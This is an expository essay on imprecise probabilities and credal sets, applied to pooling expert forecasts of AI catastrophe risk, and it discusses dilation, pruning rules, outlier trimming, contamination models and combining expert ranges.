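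James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, replied that what you saw is evidence about the toss. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance should lower their credence in heads to 10% on seeing the claim face up, and someone who gave it 90% should raise theirs to 90%. The observation is irrelevant only for someone who started at 50%. If you have no definite credence in the claim, you have learned something about the toss without knowing whether it makes heads more or less likely. The coin's fairness fixes your credence in heads before you look, but need not afterwards.

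Pedersen and Wheeler think that discussions of these cases, including Joyce's, use the word "independent" in two senses. For a single probability function, two events are independent exactly when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For a set, the two are not equivalent, as with the two safeguards in the convex hull. In the example of the anonymous source, A is independent of D but not of whether A and D match, except for the member at *d* = 0.5. If A and the report were independent in every member, dilation could not occur. Pedersen and Wheeler also give conditions meant to be necessary and sufficient for dilation. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, show that some of these do not hold in general, though the short argument about correlation doesn't depend on them.

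These replies explain why dilation happens, but part of White's complaint remains. If you know that your credence in A will be 10–90% tomorrow whatever you learn, it seems strange to hold it at exactly 50% today. The best answer is that both results produce the same range, but each member's place in it depends on the result. The member that moves to 10% after a pass moves to 90% after a failure, and the others switch in the same way. Each result has a 50% chance, so every member's two possible credences still average 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a range leaves out part of the opinion behind it, and here that omission makes today's 50% seem strange.

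Dilation is much less puzzling for a panel than for one person. If one expert gives the source a 10% chance of telling the truth and another gives it 90%, their probabilities that the model passed the test will be 10% and 90% after the report. Neither has become less certain of their own opinion. They had disagreed only about the source, and the report led them to disagree about the test too. With equal weights, the linear pool is 50% both before and after the report, so someone who saw only the average would see no change.

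Dilation is a more serious problem for a single person who adopts the set as their own opinion. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that it conflicts with the standard result that free information is worth having, so such a person might have reason to refuse free information. Dilation is also hard to avoid by choosing a different mathematical framework. Wheeler, in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, says that Walley's theory escapes all the updating anomalies that Gong and Meng describe except dilation. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider avoiding it by restricting the sets people may hold or by changing how people update them.

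### Removing members that predicted badly

The usual change to the updating rule is pruning, which removes members whose predictions have been poor. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grove and Halpern, 2009) describes the strictest version, maximum-likelihood updating, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied in 1993. This rule keeps only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions them on it.

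A relative-likelihood cut-off is more lenient. The rule in Cattaneo's *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* keeps every member whose probability for the evidence was at least α times the highest among all members, where α is between 0 and 1. When α is close to 0, the rule is nearly the same as conditioning, and at 1 it would be maximum-likelihood updating.

For example, suppose the sceptics gave some near-term event a 2% chance, the concerned experts gave it 40%, and neither group thinks the event affects the risk of catastrophe. If the event happens, a cut-off of 0.1 removes the sceptics from the set, because they gave it one twentieth of the probability that the concerned experts did. Conditioning alone would keep both groups in the set and leave their estimates of the risk unchanged. A Bayesian who began with equal weights on the two groups would reduce the sceptics'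 weight to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40), or 4.8%, but would not remove them.

| Rule | What happens to the sceptics | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | They stay | 0.12% to 20% |
| Cut-off of 0.1, plain list | They drop out | 20% |
| Cut-off of 0.1, convex hull | They drop out, but some averages that include them stay | 10.6% to 20% |
| Equal prior weights | Their weight falls from 50% to 4.8% | 19.1% |

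The third row shows that pruning a hull can leave a much wider range than pruning a plain list. An average weighted 94.7% sceptic and 5.3% concerned gives the event a 4% chance, just enough to avoid removal. Conditioning on the event then reduces the sceptics' share of that average to 47%, which gives a 10.6% probability of catastrophe.

If the event had not happened, the groups' probabilities for what occurred would have been 98% and 60%. A cut-off of 0.1 would have kept both groups. Maximum-likelihood updating would have removed the concerned experts, which seems harsh when they had given the event only a 40% chance.

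*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) offers a compromise between pruning and conditioning. It gives each member a weight, multiplies that weight by the probability the member gave to the evidence, and removes no members. In the example, the sceptics would end up with a twentieth of the concerned experts' weight. The weights can then determine how much each member matters in a decision, without the members being averaged. The paper stresses that this approach is appropriate only if the process that generates the evidence is stable. That condition is hard to meet for AI, since a good record on language-model benchmarks may be a poor guide to what more powerful systems will do.

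### The case for pruning

Pruning takes into account how well each member predicted the evidence. Conditioning removes a member that gave the evidence zero probability but fully retains one that gave it a one-in-a-billion chance. Cattaneo objects to this jump because a tiny change in the initial opinions can then make a large difference to the result. Pruning with a cut-off removes the jump. It also lets people start from complete ignorance and still learn, since it eventually discards the members that caused inertia in the coin example.

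With only two members, a cut-off also has a limited chance of removing the wrong one. Suppose the sceptics' probabilities are correct. Consider all the outcomes that the concerned experts thought at least ten times as likely as the sceptics did. The concerned experts' probabilities for these outcomes add up to at most 1, so the sceptics' add up to at most 0.1. A cut-off of 0.1 therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of removing the sceptics if they are right. But each additional rival can raise that chance by up to another one in ten, so the guarantee is worthless for a survey of a thousand people. In a large and varied group, someone will have given a high probability to almost anything that happens.

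Grove and Halpern's results add indirect support for removing members, because they weaken the case for conditioning every member. Bas van Fraassen showed that conditioning is the only rule for a single probability function that meets two simple requirements. The evidence must end up with probability 1, and the result must not depend on how finely one describes the possibilities. Grove and Halpern show that many rules for sets meet both, including maximum-likelihood updating. They need seven requirements to single out conditioning, and they admit that the extra ones are less compelling. One is that updating a set must be the same as updating each member separately and collecting the results. Anyone who wants to remove members will reject this, because whether to keep a member depends on how well the others predicted.

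### The case against it

Another of the seven requirements, that learning two things in sequence should have the same effect as learning them together, is harder to give up. Maximum-likelihood updating can violate it. Suppose one expert gave a first event 50% and a second event 10% if the first occurred, while another gave them 40% and 90%. If both events happen, updating after each one removes the second expert at the first step. Updating once on both events removes the first expert, who gave the pair a 5% chance compared with the second's 36%. Cut-offs can have the same problem. Cattaneo's solution is to carry every member's likelihood forward as part of the model, which keeps a record of how well each has done so far.

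Pruning can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose a set has two members that both give event A a 50% chance. The first gives a test an 80% chance of a positive result, and gives A 60% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one. The second gives the test a 20% chance of a positive result, and gives A 10% after a positive result and 60% after a negative one. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the member that gave the observed result the higher probability, which is the first after a positive result and the second after a negative one. Either way, the probability of A rises to 60%. Someone who uses this rule would sell a one-dollar ticket on A for 50 cents before the test and buy it back for 60 cents afterwards, losing 10 cents whatever happened. Conditioning both members and keeping them avoids the loss but produces dilation, because the probability of A goes from 50% to a range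 of 10% to 60% after either result.

Peden and colleagues discuss three replies that Bradley suggested in defence of cut-offs. One can use a lower cut-off, accept some risk of incoherence in return for faster learning, or judge a series of bets as a whole. Peden and colleagues point out that the last reply works only for people who can remember their earlier bets.

They also worry that a cut-off may discard members on too little evidence. In their example, the members' probabilities that a coin lands heads range from 1% to 99%, and the cut-off is 0.75. After one toss lands heads, the rule discards every member below about 74%, including the one at 50%, which represents a fair coin. Nobody should conclude from one toss that a coin is biased. A cut-off of 0.1 would keep the 50% member, but the problem returns when there are more possible outcomes. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, the rule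 would discard a member that gives every ticket the same 0.1% chance if any other member gave the winning ticket more than 1%.

Peden and colleagues also simulated agents that observe four more tosses of a coin in each of 1,000 rounds and may then bet on the next. An agent with a cut-off of 0.75 did no better than one that conditioned every member. Both did worse than a Bayesian with a single flat prior when the coin was heavily biased, and about as well as the Bayesian otherwise. These results may understate how well other cut-off rules would do. In this version of the rule, the lower probability of heads is usually three quarters of the upper one, so an agent that starts from complete ignorance still gives heads a probability of 75–100% after 200 heads in a row. If the cut-off applied to the probability that each member had given to the whole run, only members that put the probability of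 heads above 99.8% would remain.

A different objection to maximum-likelihood updating is that it can reverse a person's dislike of bets with unknown odds. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, constructs a case in which such a person, after updating, prefers a bet on an urn of unknown composition to one on an urn with known odds. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes a more general rule, under which people keep the conditional beliefs they are most confident in and give up the others. Conditioning and maximum likelihood are both special cases. To use Hill's rule, a panel would need to know how confident its members are in each belief, which surveys of AI risk rarely measure.

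### What the forecasters' record shows

Removing members from a panel on AI risk requires predictions that we can already check. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the participants in its 2022 tournament on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

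| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.43 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 0.29 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.46 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.27 |

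Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had also given lower estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. This alone doesn't justify removing the low estimates from the set.

Whether a cut-off of 0.1 would remove the superforecasters depends on how we count the evidence. If we apply it to each question separately, they stay, because no ratio in the table is below 0.1. If we treat the four results as independent, the ratios multiply to 0.015 and the cut-off removes the superforecasters. But the results are far from independent, because anyone who expected slow progress in language models would have been wrong on several of the questions at once. If we treat all four as one surprise and use the groups' average probabilities, 9.7% and 24.6%, the ratio is 0.39 and the superforecasters stay. A Bayesian who started with equal weights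 on the two groups would leave the superforecasters with 1.5% of the weight when treating the results as independent, and 28% when treating them as one surprise.

The choice of questions also matters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Over all the short-run questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, so combining forecasts helped far more than picking the better group would have.

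The institute also tested directly whether more accurate participants had different views about long-run risks from less accurate ones. It found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. This is good evidence against removing people from a panel on AI risk because of their general forecasting record. It is weaker evidence against removing them because of their record on AI alone, since the test also included questions on topics such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, which may hide a relationship that holds for AI.

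Even a strong relationship would not justify removing someone's whole outlook. A sceptic may have expected slow progress and also believed that people will keep control of advanced AI however quickly it arrives. The olympiad result is strong evidence against the first belief but perhaps hardly any against the second. Pruning would discard both beliefs, whereas conditioning can separate them, because the sceptic's own probability function specifies how much the risk should rise if progress is faster. People may not revise their estimates by as much as their earlier opinions imply, though, and a panel can find out only by asking them again.

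The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he has, the ratio of the superforecasters' probability to the experts' will be 0.11, and a cut-off of 0.1 will narrowly keep the superforecasters in the set. If he hasn't, the groups will have given 99% and 91% to what happened, which will barely distinguish them.

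## How outliers fix the bounds, and what trimming and contamination models do

Pruning removes members of a credal set because they predicted badly. But a panel may want to limit each expert's influence before anyone has a track record, because the lower and upper probabilities of an event depend only on the lowest and highest estimates. Suppose 1,000 researchers all put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and one more joins who says 99%. The mean rises to 5.09% and the median stays at 5%, but the range widens from a single point to 5–99%. If the newcomer says 0.001% instead, the mean falls only to 4.995%, while the lower probability falls by a factor of 5,000.

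Outliers have a limited effect on a mean of probabilities because every answer lies between 0 and 1. One person among 1,000 cannot move it by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The median is even more stable when many people give similar answers, but not when a panel is evenly split. With 11 sceptics at 0.12% and 11 concerned experts at 20%, the median and the mean are both 10.06%. Adding one expert at 99% moves the median to 20%, while adding one at 0.001% instead moves it to 0.12%. The mean would move only to 13.9% or 9.6%.

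The range also depends on how many people answer. Suppose one researcher in 200 would say 99% or more, either out of conviction or because they misread the question. A panel of 20 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 1,000 has a 99% chance. Two surveys of the same profession could therefore report very different upper probabilities. Among the 88 superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of zero.

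Elkin and Pettigrew point out that someone who knows how the panel will pool its opinions can exploit the method. An expert with an extreme and unsupported view can submit a credence near 0 or 1 and stretch the group's range to something like 1–99%, which expresses almost no opinion. However, an extremist who widens the set this way cannot remove anyone else's opinion from it.

### Dropping people and dropping numbers

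Statisticians often deal with outliers by trimming, which means discarding a fixed share of the lowest and highest values. If an analyst removes members from a panel entirely, the set of remaining probability functions and its convex hull are both still proper credal sets.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes a similar method for averages, dropping the forecasts with the lowest and highest means and taking the linear pool of the rest. This is mainly meant to correct underconfidence, since a linear pool of very diverse forecasts tends to be too spread out. *Forecast combinations* (2022) also describes the opposite method, interior trimming, which drops the moderate forecasts to make an overconfident pool less confident. Interior trimming would not change the bounds of a credal set, because moderate forecasts don't affect them.

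Trimming extreme estimates narrows the range more when they are isolated. Two AI experts in the tournament gave estimates far below the rest. Without them, the AI experts' lower probability of extinction by 2100 would be about one in a thousand. Dropping the two highest estimates would change the upper probability much less, because other experts gave similar answers.

Trimming has little effect on a bound when many experts share an extreme answer. In the panel of 22, the upper probability stays at 20% until the analyst has dropped all 11 concerned experts. Trimming may also leave a lower probability of zero. In the AI Impacts survey, enough people answered 0% that the lower probability would still be zero after dropping 5% of respondents from each end. An analyst could drop more people from one end than from the other, but according to *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic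 Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020), equal trimming protects against outliers, whereas unequal trimming corrects a bias that the forecasters share. An analyst who drops only the low answers about AI is therefore assuming that the panel's estimates are too low.

An analyst who drops whole members must also choose which question to judge them extreme on. As with pruning, dropping a member removes all of that person's views from the set, including any ordinary ones on other questions. New evidence can also change who is most extreme. Suppose one expert gives extinction 1% and a lesser disaster 19%, for a total of 20%, while another gives extinction 15% and a lesser disaster 0%. If both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as otherwise, their totals become 26.6% and 63.8%. Trimming the highest total would therefore drop the first expert before the update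 but the second after it.

It may seem fairer to keep everyone and trim the numbers for each event separately, but the results may not fit together. Suppose three experts give three outcomes these probabilities:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second expert | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Third expert | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| After dropping the highest and lowest value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

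The trimmed values sum to 0.3, although one of the three outcomes has to happen. A group that used these values as prices would sell a one-dollar ticket on each outcome for 11 cents, collecting 33 cents in total and owing a dollar whichever outcome occurred.

Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig (2023), in *Vertical Barrier Models as Unified Distortions*, call lower and upper probabilities coherent if there is a set of probability functions whose smallest and largest values for every event are exactly those bounds. The bounds here are not coherent, because no probability function fits them.

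Trimmed bounds can also be incoherent in a way that is harder to notice. If a fourth expert gives each outcome one third, dropping the highest and lowest values leaves a range of 10–33.3% for each outcome. Three probabilities that are each at most one third can sum to one only if each is exactly one third, so the fourth expert's probability function is the only one within the bounds. An analyst who tightened the bounds to make them coherent would end up adopting that expert's opinion and ignoring the other three.

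Trimming event by event is safe for a series of deadlines. Everyone's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is at least as high as their probability of one by 2050, so the second-lowest answer for 2100 is at least as high as the second-lowest for 2050. The trimmed answers therefore still rise or stay level as the deadline moves later, as they should. The problem returns when the analyst separately trims the probabilities of different kinds of catastrophe.

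### Allowing for an error of unknown shape

Contamination models take a different approach. They start with one central probability function *p*, such as an average of the panel, and allow for the possibility that it is partly wrong. The contamination class contains every function of the form

(1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*,

where *e* is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and *q* can be any probability function. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, interpret *e* as the amount of error in *p* that one considers possible.

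An event has its lowest probability when *q* gives it 0 and its highest when *q* gives it 1, so for any uncertain event the bounds are

(1 − *e*)*p* and (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*.

With *p* = 10% and *e* = 0.1, the range is 9% to 19%. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the class can also be defined by its lower bounds alone, as exactly the functions that give every event at least 1 − *e* times its probability under *p*. This works because meeting these minimums uses 1 − *e* of the probability, and the remaining *e* can be distributed in any way.

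The width of the range is always *e*, however likely the event is, so for a rare event the upper probability is only slightly above *e*. With *p* = 0.1% and *e* = 0.05, the range is 0.095% to about 5.1%. If the panel had said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the upper probability would still have been 5.0%.

This may suit someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind the panel's estimate is worthless. If it is worthless, the estimate gives no reason to rule out a much higher risk. But the same argument would give an upper probability of at least 5% to anything that could conceivably happen, including an alien invasion. A regulator who read "up to 5.1%" as the panel's view would be misled, since nearly all of that figure comes from the analyst's choice of *e*.

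Berger and Berliner also consider limiting *q*, for instance by requiring the resulting distribution to have only one peak. This makes sense for a quantity such as the year in which some kind of AI arrives, where an unrestricted *q* could put all its probability on a single day. The one-peak requirement doesn't apply to a yes-or-no question, because the distribution over two answers has no such shape to restrict.

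One could instead apply contamination to each expert separately and then combine the results, but this doesn't reduce the influence of outliers. In an example from *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), four estimates of an event's probability run from 0.1 to 0.4. Contamination widens this range to 0.09 to 0.58, and the lowest and highest contaminated estimates still set the bounds. Using a larger *e* for less trusted experts doesn't help. An expert whose estimate is 99% contributes a range of 49.5% to 99.5% when *e* = 0.5, so distrusting that expert raises the upper probability slightly.

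### Keeping the error within the panel's opinions

A stricter version requires *q* to lie in the convex hull of the experts' opinions. The lower bound is then (1 − *e*) times the central probability plus *e* times the lowest expert probability, and the upper bound uses the highest expert probability instead. In the two-group example, with *p* = 10% and *e* = 0.1, the lower bound is 9% + 0.012%, or about 9.0%, and the upper bound is 9% + 2%, or 11.0%. A new expert at 99% would raise the upper bound to 18.9% if the centre stayed at 10%, so outliers still set the bounds, but with a tenth of their previous influence.

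Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, derive a rule of this form from assumptions about how people choose when their only information is a set of probabilities. In their theory, *e* is a matter of preference. Someone with *e* = 0 acts on the central function alone, and someone with *e* = 1 acts on the worst case in the whole set. Two people could therefore agree that a set describes what is known but shrink it by different amounts. This is fine when each is deciding for themselves, but it makes the shrunken set a poor summary of what the panel thinks.

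Their choice of centre, the Steiner point, causes a further problem for panels. The Steiner point is a kind of geometric middle of the set. For a yes-or-no event it is the midpoint of the range, so it depends only on the two most extreme experts. If someone at 99% joins the two-group panel, the midpoint jumps from about 10% to about 50%, and with *e* = 0.1 the range becomes 44.6% to 54.5%. This would happen even if a thousand other people had said 5%. A centre that resists outliers has to account for how many people hold each opinion, which the set doesn't record.

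### What evidence does to a contaminated set

A result that Peter Huber published in 1973, which Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) restate in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, gives the bounds after conditioning every member of the unrestricted class. Let *p*(A | x) be the probability that the central function gives to event A after updating on evidence x, and let *e*\* = *e*/(1 − *e*). For each world, divide the probability of the evidence in that world by the overall probability that *p* gave to the evidence. Let *r*(A) be the largest of these ratios among the worlds where A happens, and *r*(not A) the largest among the others. Then

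upper probability = (*p*(A | x) + *e*\**r*(A)) / (1 + *e*\**r*(A)),

lower probability = *p*(A | x) / (1 + *e*\**r*(not A)).

Suppose *p* is 10%, *e* is 0.1 and a finding is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The central probability rises from 10% to 35.7%, *r* is 3.57 for catastrophe and 0.71 for no catastrophe, and the range rises from 9–19% to 33.1–54.0%. With only two worlds, updating the two ends of the original range gives the same result.

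When there are more worlds, the upper probability can depend on a scenario that nobody on the panel takes seriously. Suppose *p* gives almost no probability to some specific kind of catastrophe, but the finding is 100 times as likely if that kind is coming as if no catastrophe is. Since *q* can be any distribution, it can put all its probability on that kind. The central probability hardly changes from 35.7%, but the upper probability rises from 54.0% to 92.8%. Al-Labadi and Evans connect such sensitivity to conflict between the prior and the data, where the truth lies in a region to which the prior gave little probability. A contaminated set can therefore be narrow while events go as expected and suddenly become very wide after a surprise. This seems reasonable, but it is inconvenient for anyone who has to plan around the range.

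### The price of a centre

A contamination model requires choosing how to average the probabilities, a choice that using a set was supposed to avoid. If the centre is the linear pool of the two groups, 10.1%, then *e* = 0.1 gives a range of 9.1% to 19.1%. If it is the geometric pool, 1.7%, the range is 1.5% to 11.5%. A safety rule that is justified only if the risk is above 5% is therefore justified across the whole first range but only part of the second.

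Neither range includes either group's own estimate (0.12% or 20%). With the linear pool as the centre, *e* would have to be about 0.99 to include the sceptics' estimate, because the lower bound falls only in proportion to 1 − *e*. The range would then run from 0.12% to 98.9%. Contamination describes a split panel badly, and suits one whose members mostly agree but might all be wrong together.

Contamination also violates external Bayesianity, the condition that the order of pooling and updating shouldn't matter. It does so even when the centre is the geometric pool, which satisfies the condition on its own. With *e* = 0.1, updating the two groups on the five-to-one finding and then pooling and contaminating gives a range of 7.2% to 17.2%. Pooling and contaminating before updating gives 7.2% to 39.5%. Applying the same *e* to a new pool each year is therefore inconsistent with updating last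 year's set.

No obvious data could determine *e*, either. For ordinary forecasts, one could check how often similar panels had been badly wrong, but there is no such record for existential catastrophes.

### Other neighbourhoods of a central opinion

A contamination class is one of several "neighbourhoods" that statisticians define around a central function. *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019) compares six of them. The table shows four, chosen to illustrate how differently they treat rare events. In the table, *e* measures the size of each neighbourhood, and bounds that would fall below 0 or above 1 are set to 0 or 1.

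| Model | Bounds for an event | *p* = 10%, *e* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.1%, *e* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | (1 − *e*)*p* to (1 − *e*)*p* + *e* | 9% to 19% | 0.095% to 5.1% |
| Total variation | *p* − *e* to *p* + *e* | 0% to 20% | 0% to 5.1% |
| Pari-mutuel | (1 + *e*)*p* − *e* to (1 + *e*)*p* | 1% to 11% | 0% to 0.105% |
| Constant odds ratio | Odds times (1 − *e*) to odds divided by (1 − *e*) | 9.1% to 11.0% | 0.095% to 0.105% |

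The total variation model allows every probability function that differs from *p* by at most *e* on any event. It always contains the contamination class, as *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) mentions. For a rare event, the two have nearly the same upper bound, but total variation also lets the lower bound fall to zero. If it does, updating on warning signs cannot raise it.

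The pari-mutuel model comes from horse racing, where the bookmaker charges a little more than the fair price for each bet. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) treats the model's upper bound as a more realistic selling price. The mark-up is proportional to *p*, so the upper probability of a rare event stays small, but the lower probability again falls to zero.

The constant odds ratio model limits how far the odds can differ from those of *p* in either direction. An advantage for panels is that shared evidence doesn't change the allowed difference, just as it doesn't change the ratio between the two groups' odds. This is easiest to see in the version that limits the relative odds of every pair of worlds. If the centre is a geometric pool, the whole procedure is externally Bayesian.

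For the yes-or-no question in the two-group example, this model can reproduce the hull. The sceptics' odds are about 14.4 times lower than those of the geometric pool, and the concerned experts' odds are about 14.4 times higher. Setting *e* to 0.93 allows for that difference and gives a range of 0.12% to 20%. But if an analyst chooses *e* to fit the two groups, the most extreme experts again set the bounds.

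Miranda and colleagues think contamination is probably the best model overall, though this depends on which properties matter most. Their criteria are mainly mathematical, such as how many corner points the set has. With ten possible outcomes, a contamination class has at most 10 corners and a constant odds ratio neighbourhood can have 1,022, which matters for computation. They don't compare how the models treat rare events, which is probably more important for AI risk. If a panel estimates 0.1% and might be wrong by some factor, we need a model based on odds, but if its whole analysis might be mistaken, we need something more like contamination.

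### Reasons to keep the outliers

These remedies all assume that an answer far from the others is probably a mistake. That is reasonable for thermometer readings, but in risk assessment a person may give such an answer because they know about a danger that the others have missed. Averages in general are poor at combining information held by different people, and Satopää counts trimmed means among these averages in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*. Trimming loses even more of the information if the people with the most extreme answers are the ones who have it.

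After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the low ones from management. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the highest estimates were the closest. Such stories can mislead, because people remember dissenters who were right and forget the many who predicted disasters that never came.

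A dissenter who is probably wrong can still be worth hearing. Suppose everyone on a panel puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% except one person, who says 99%. Someone who gives the dissenter a 1% chance of being right, and the majority a 99% chance, should put the risk at about 1.1%, eleven times the majority's figure. This is a good reason to keep the dissenter's estimate, but it doesn't support using the full range, because the calculation depends on giving the dissenter a small weight and the hull has no weights.

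People who give unusually low estimates can have good reasons too, and whether an estimate is an outlier depends a good deal on who else the organisers invited. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%. On a panel of AI safety researchers, that figure would look like a mistake, but it would not have been among the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' estimates for extinction by 2100.

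Elkin and Pettigrew think that a person who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, or an expert with a radically unsupported view, should get little weight if any. They also worry that ignoring such people altogether could lead to a form of dictatorship, and they leave open how best to handle them. In both examples, the reason for discounting the opinion is its lack of support, which also explains its distance from the majority. Trimming by distance treats an unsupported 99% the same as a well-argued one, but a panel that asks for reasons along with numbers can tell them apart.

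## Combining experts who give ranges or degrees of belief and plausibility

So far, every expert has given a single probability. Some experts would rather give a range, such as 1% to 10%, and its width indicates roughly how firmly they hold their opinion. An expert who gives a range already has a credal set, so the panel has to combine several sets into one.

### When ranges overlap and when they conflict

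Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1–10% and another at 5–20%. The intersection, 5–10%, contains the values that both allow. The union, 1–20%, contains the values that at least one of them allows. If the ranges are 0.1–1% and 5–40% instead, the intersection is empty and the union has a gap between 1% and 5%. The convex hull of the union fills the gap and gives 0.1–40%.

Peter Walley's work on imprecise probability covers both the intersection and the hull. Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, explains the difference in terms of bets. An analyst who adopts the intersection accepts every bet that any of the experts would accept, while one who adopts the hull accepts only the bets that all of them would accept. Accepting every expert's bets guarantees a loss when the experts conflict. In the two-group example, the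 concerned experts would pay 19 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if catastrophe occurs, and the sceptics would sell the same ticket for 1 cent. An analyst who did both would lose 18 cents whether or not catastrophe occurred.

Adding experts can only narrow the intersection of their ranges, whereas it can only widen the hull. Nau criticized unions for widening in this way. But a narrow intersection may come from one overconfident expert. If twenty experts say 1–10% and another says 1–1.1%, the intersection is 1–1.1%.

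One could use the intersection when it exists and the hull when it doesn't. Troffaes objects that a tiny change in one opinion can then change the result enormously. For example, the ranges 0.1–1% and 1–20% share only the value 1%, so the combined opinion is exactly 1%. If the first expert lowers their upper limit to 0.99%, the combined range becomes 0.1–20%.

Experts can also conflict even when their ranges overlap for every outcome. Suppose one expert gives extinction 2–4% and always puts permanent disempowerment one point higher, at 3–5%, which leaves 91–95% for neither. A second expert gives extinction 4%, disempowerment 3% and neither 93%. Each of these numbers is within the first expert's range, but the two experts disagree about which disaster is more likely, so their credal sets share no probability function.

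### Trust and betting as ways to resolve a conflict

Serafín Moral and José del Sagrado suggested in 1998 that an analyst should make each expert's set less precise, according to the expert's reliability, before combining the sets. Contamination is one way to do this. With *e* = 0.05, the ranges 0.1–1% and 5–40% widen to 0.095–5.95% and 4.75–43%, which overlap from 4.75% to 5.95%. With *e* = 0.03 the ranges still don't overlap, and with *e* = 0.1 they overlap from 4.5% to 10.9%. The result depends heavily on how unreliable the analyst thinks the experts are.

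Troffaes generalises the intersection differently. The analyst imagines a representative expert and assigns each real expert a degree of trust, which is a lower probability that the representative would accept all of that expert's bets. The method then averages complete ignorance and the intersections of all compatible subgroups, using every set of weights consistent with these degrees of trust. If the experts are compatible and the analyst trusts them all completely, the result is the ordinary intersection.

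If every pair of experts conflicts, the degrees of trust cannot add to more than 1, and any remainder goes to complete ignorance. Trusting each side of the two-group example to degree 0.4 gives a range of 8.0% to 28.0%, the same as contaminating the linear pool with *e* = 0.2. Trusting each to degree 0.5 gives the linear pool, 10.1%. For experts who give single numbers and disagree, the generalised intersection is therefore an average with some ignorance added. Troffaes acknowledges that the degrees of trust are hard to measure because the representative expert is hypothetical, but suggests interpreting them in terms of how often the analyst would follow each compatible subgroup.

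In Nau's bargaining method, the experts bet against each other before an outsider asks for their probabilities. If their ranges overlap, they have no reason to bet, and the outsider sees the intersection. Suppose instead that the ranges are 20–30% and 40–50%, and a ticket pays $1 if the event happens. The first expert will sell the ticket for more than 30 cents, and the second will pay up to 40. Each further bet increases the amount both could lose and makes them less willing to bet again, until their betting rates meet.

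Nau calculates that they meet at 36.5% if the second expert tolerates twice as much financial risk as the first and neither learns anything from the other. This figure is a geometric pool of the two nearest limits, 30% and 40%, with weights of one third and two thirds. If the first expert had twice the risk tolerance instead, they would meet at 33.2%. The weights therefore depend on risk tolerance, which may be unrelated to knowledge. With equal risk tolerance, the two-group example gives 1.7%, the same as its equal-weight geometric pool.

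A bigger problem for AI risk is that these betting rates depend on both how likely a person thinks an event is and how much they would value money if it happened. Nobody could collect a bet on human extinction, so the rates for it would fall to zero however likely the experts thought it was.

### A precedent from climate science

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, collected probability ranges from experts on a comparable subject. They asked whether warming up to 2200 would trigger (start or make inevitable) each of five large changes: a reorganisation of the Atlantic overturning circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards permanent El Niño conditions.

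Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts filled in a computer questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities. For each change they chose to comment on, they said whether triggering it was more likely than not and ruled out verbal labels that didn't fit their opinion. They then gave a cautious lower and upper probability for each of three levels of warming. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them later.

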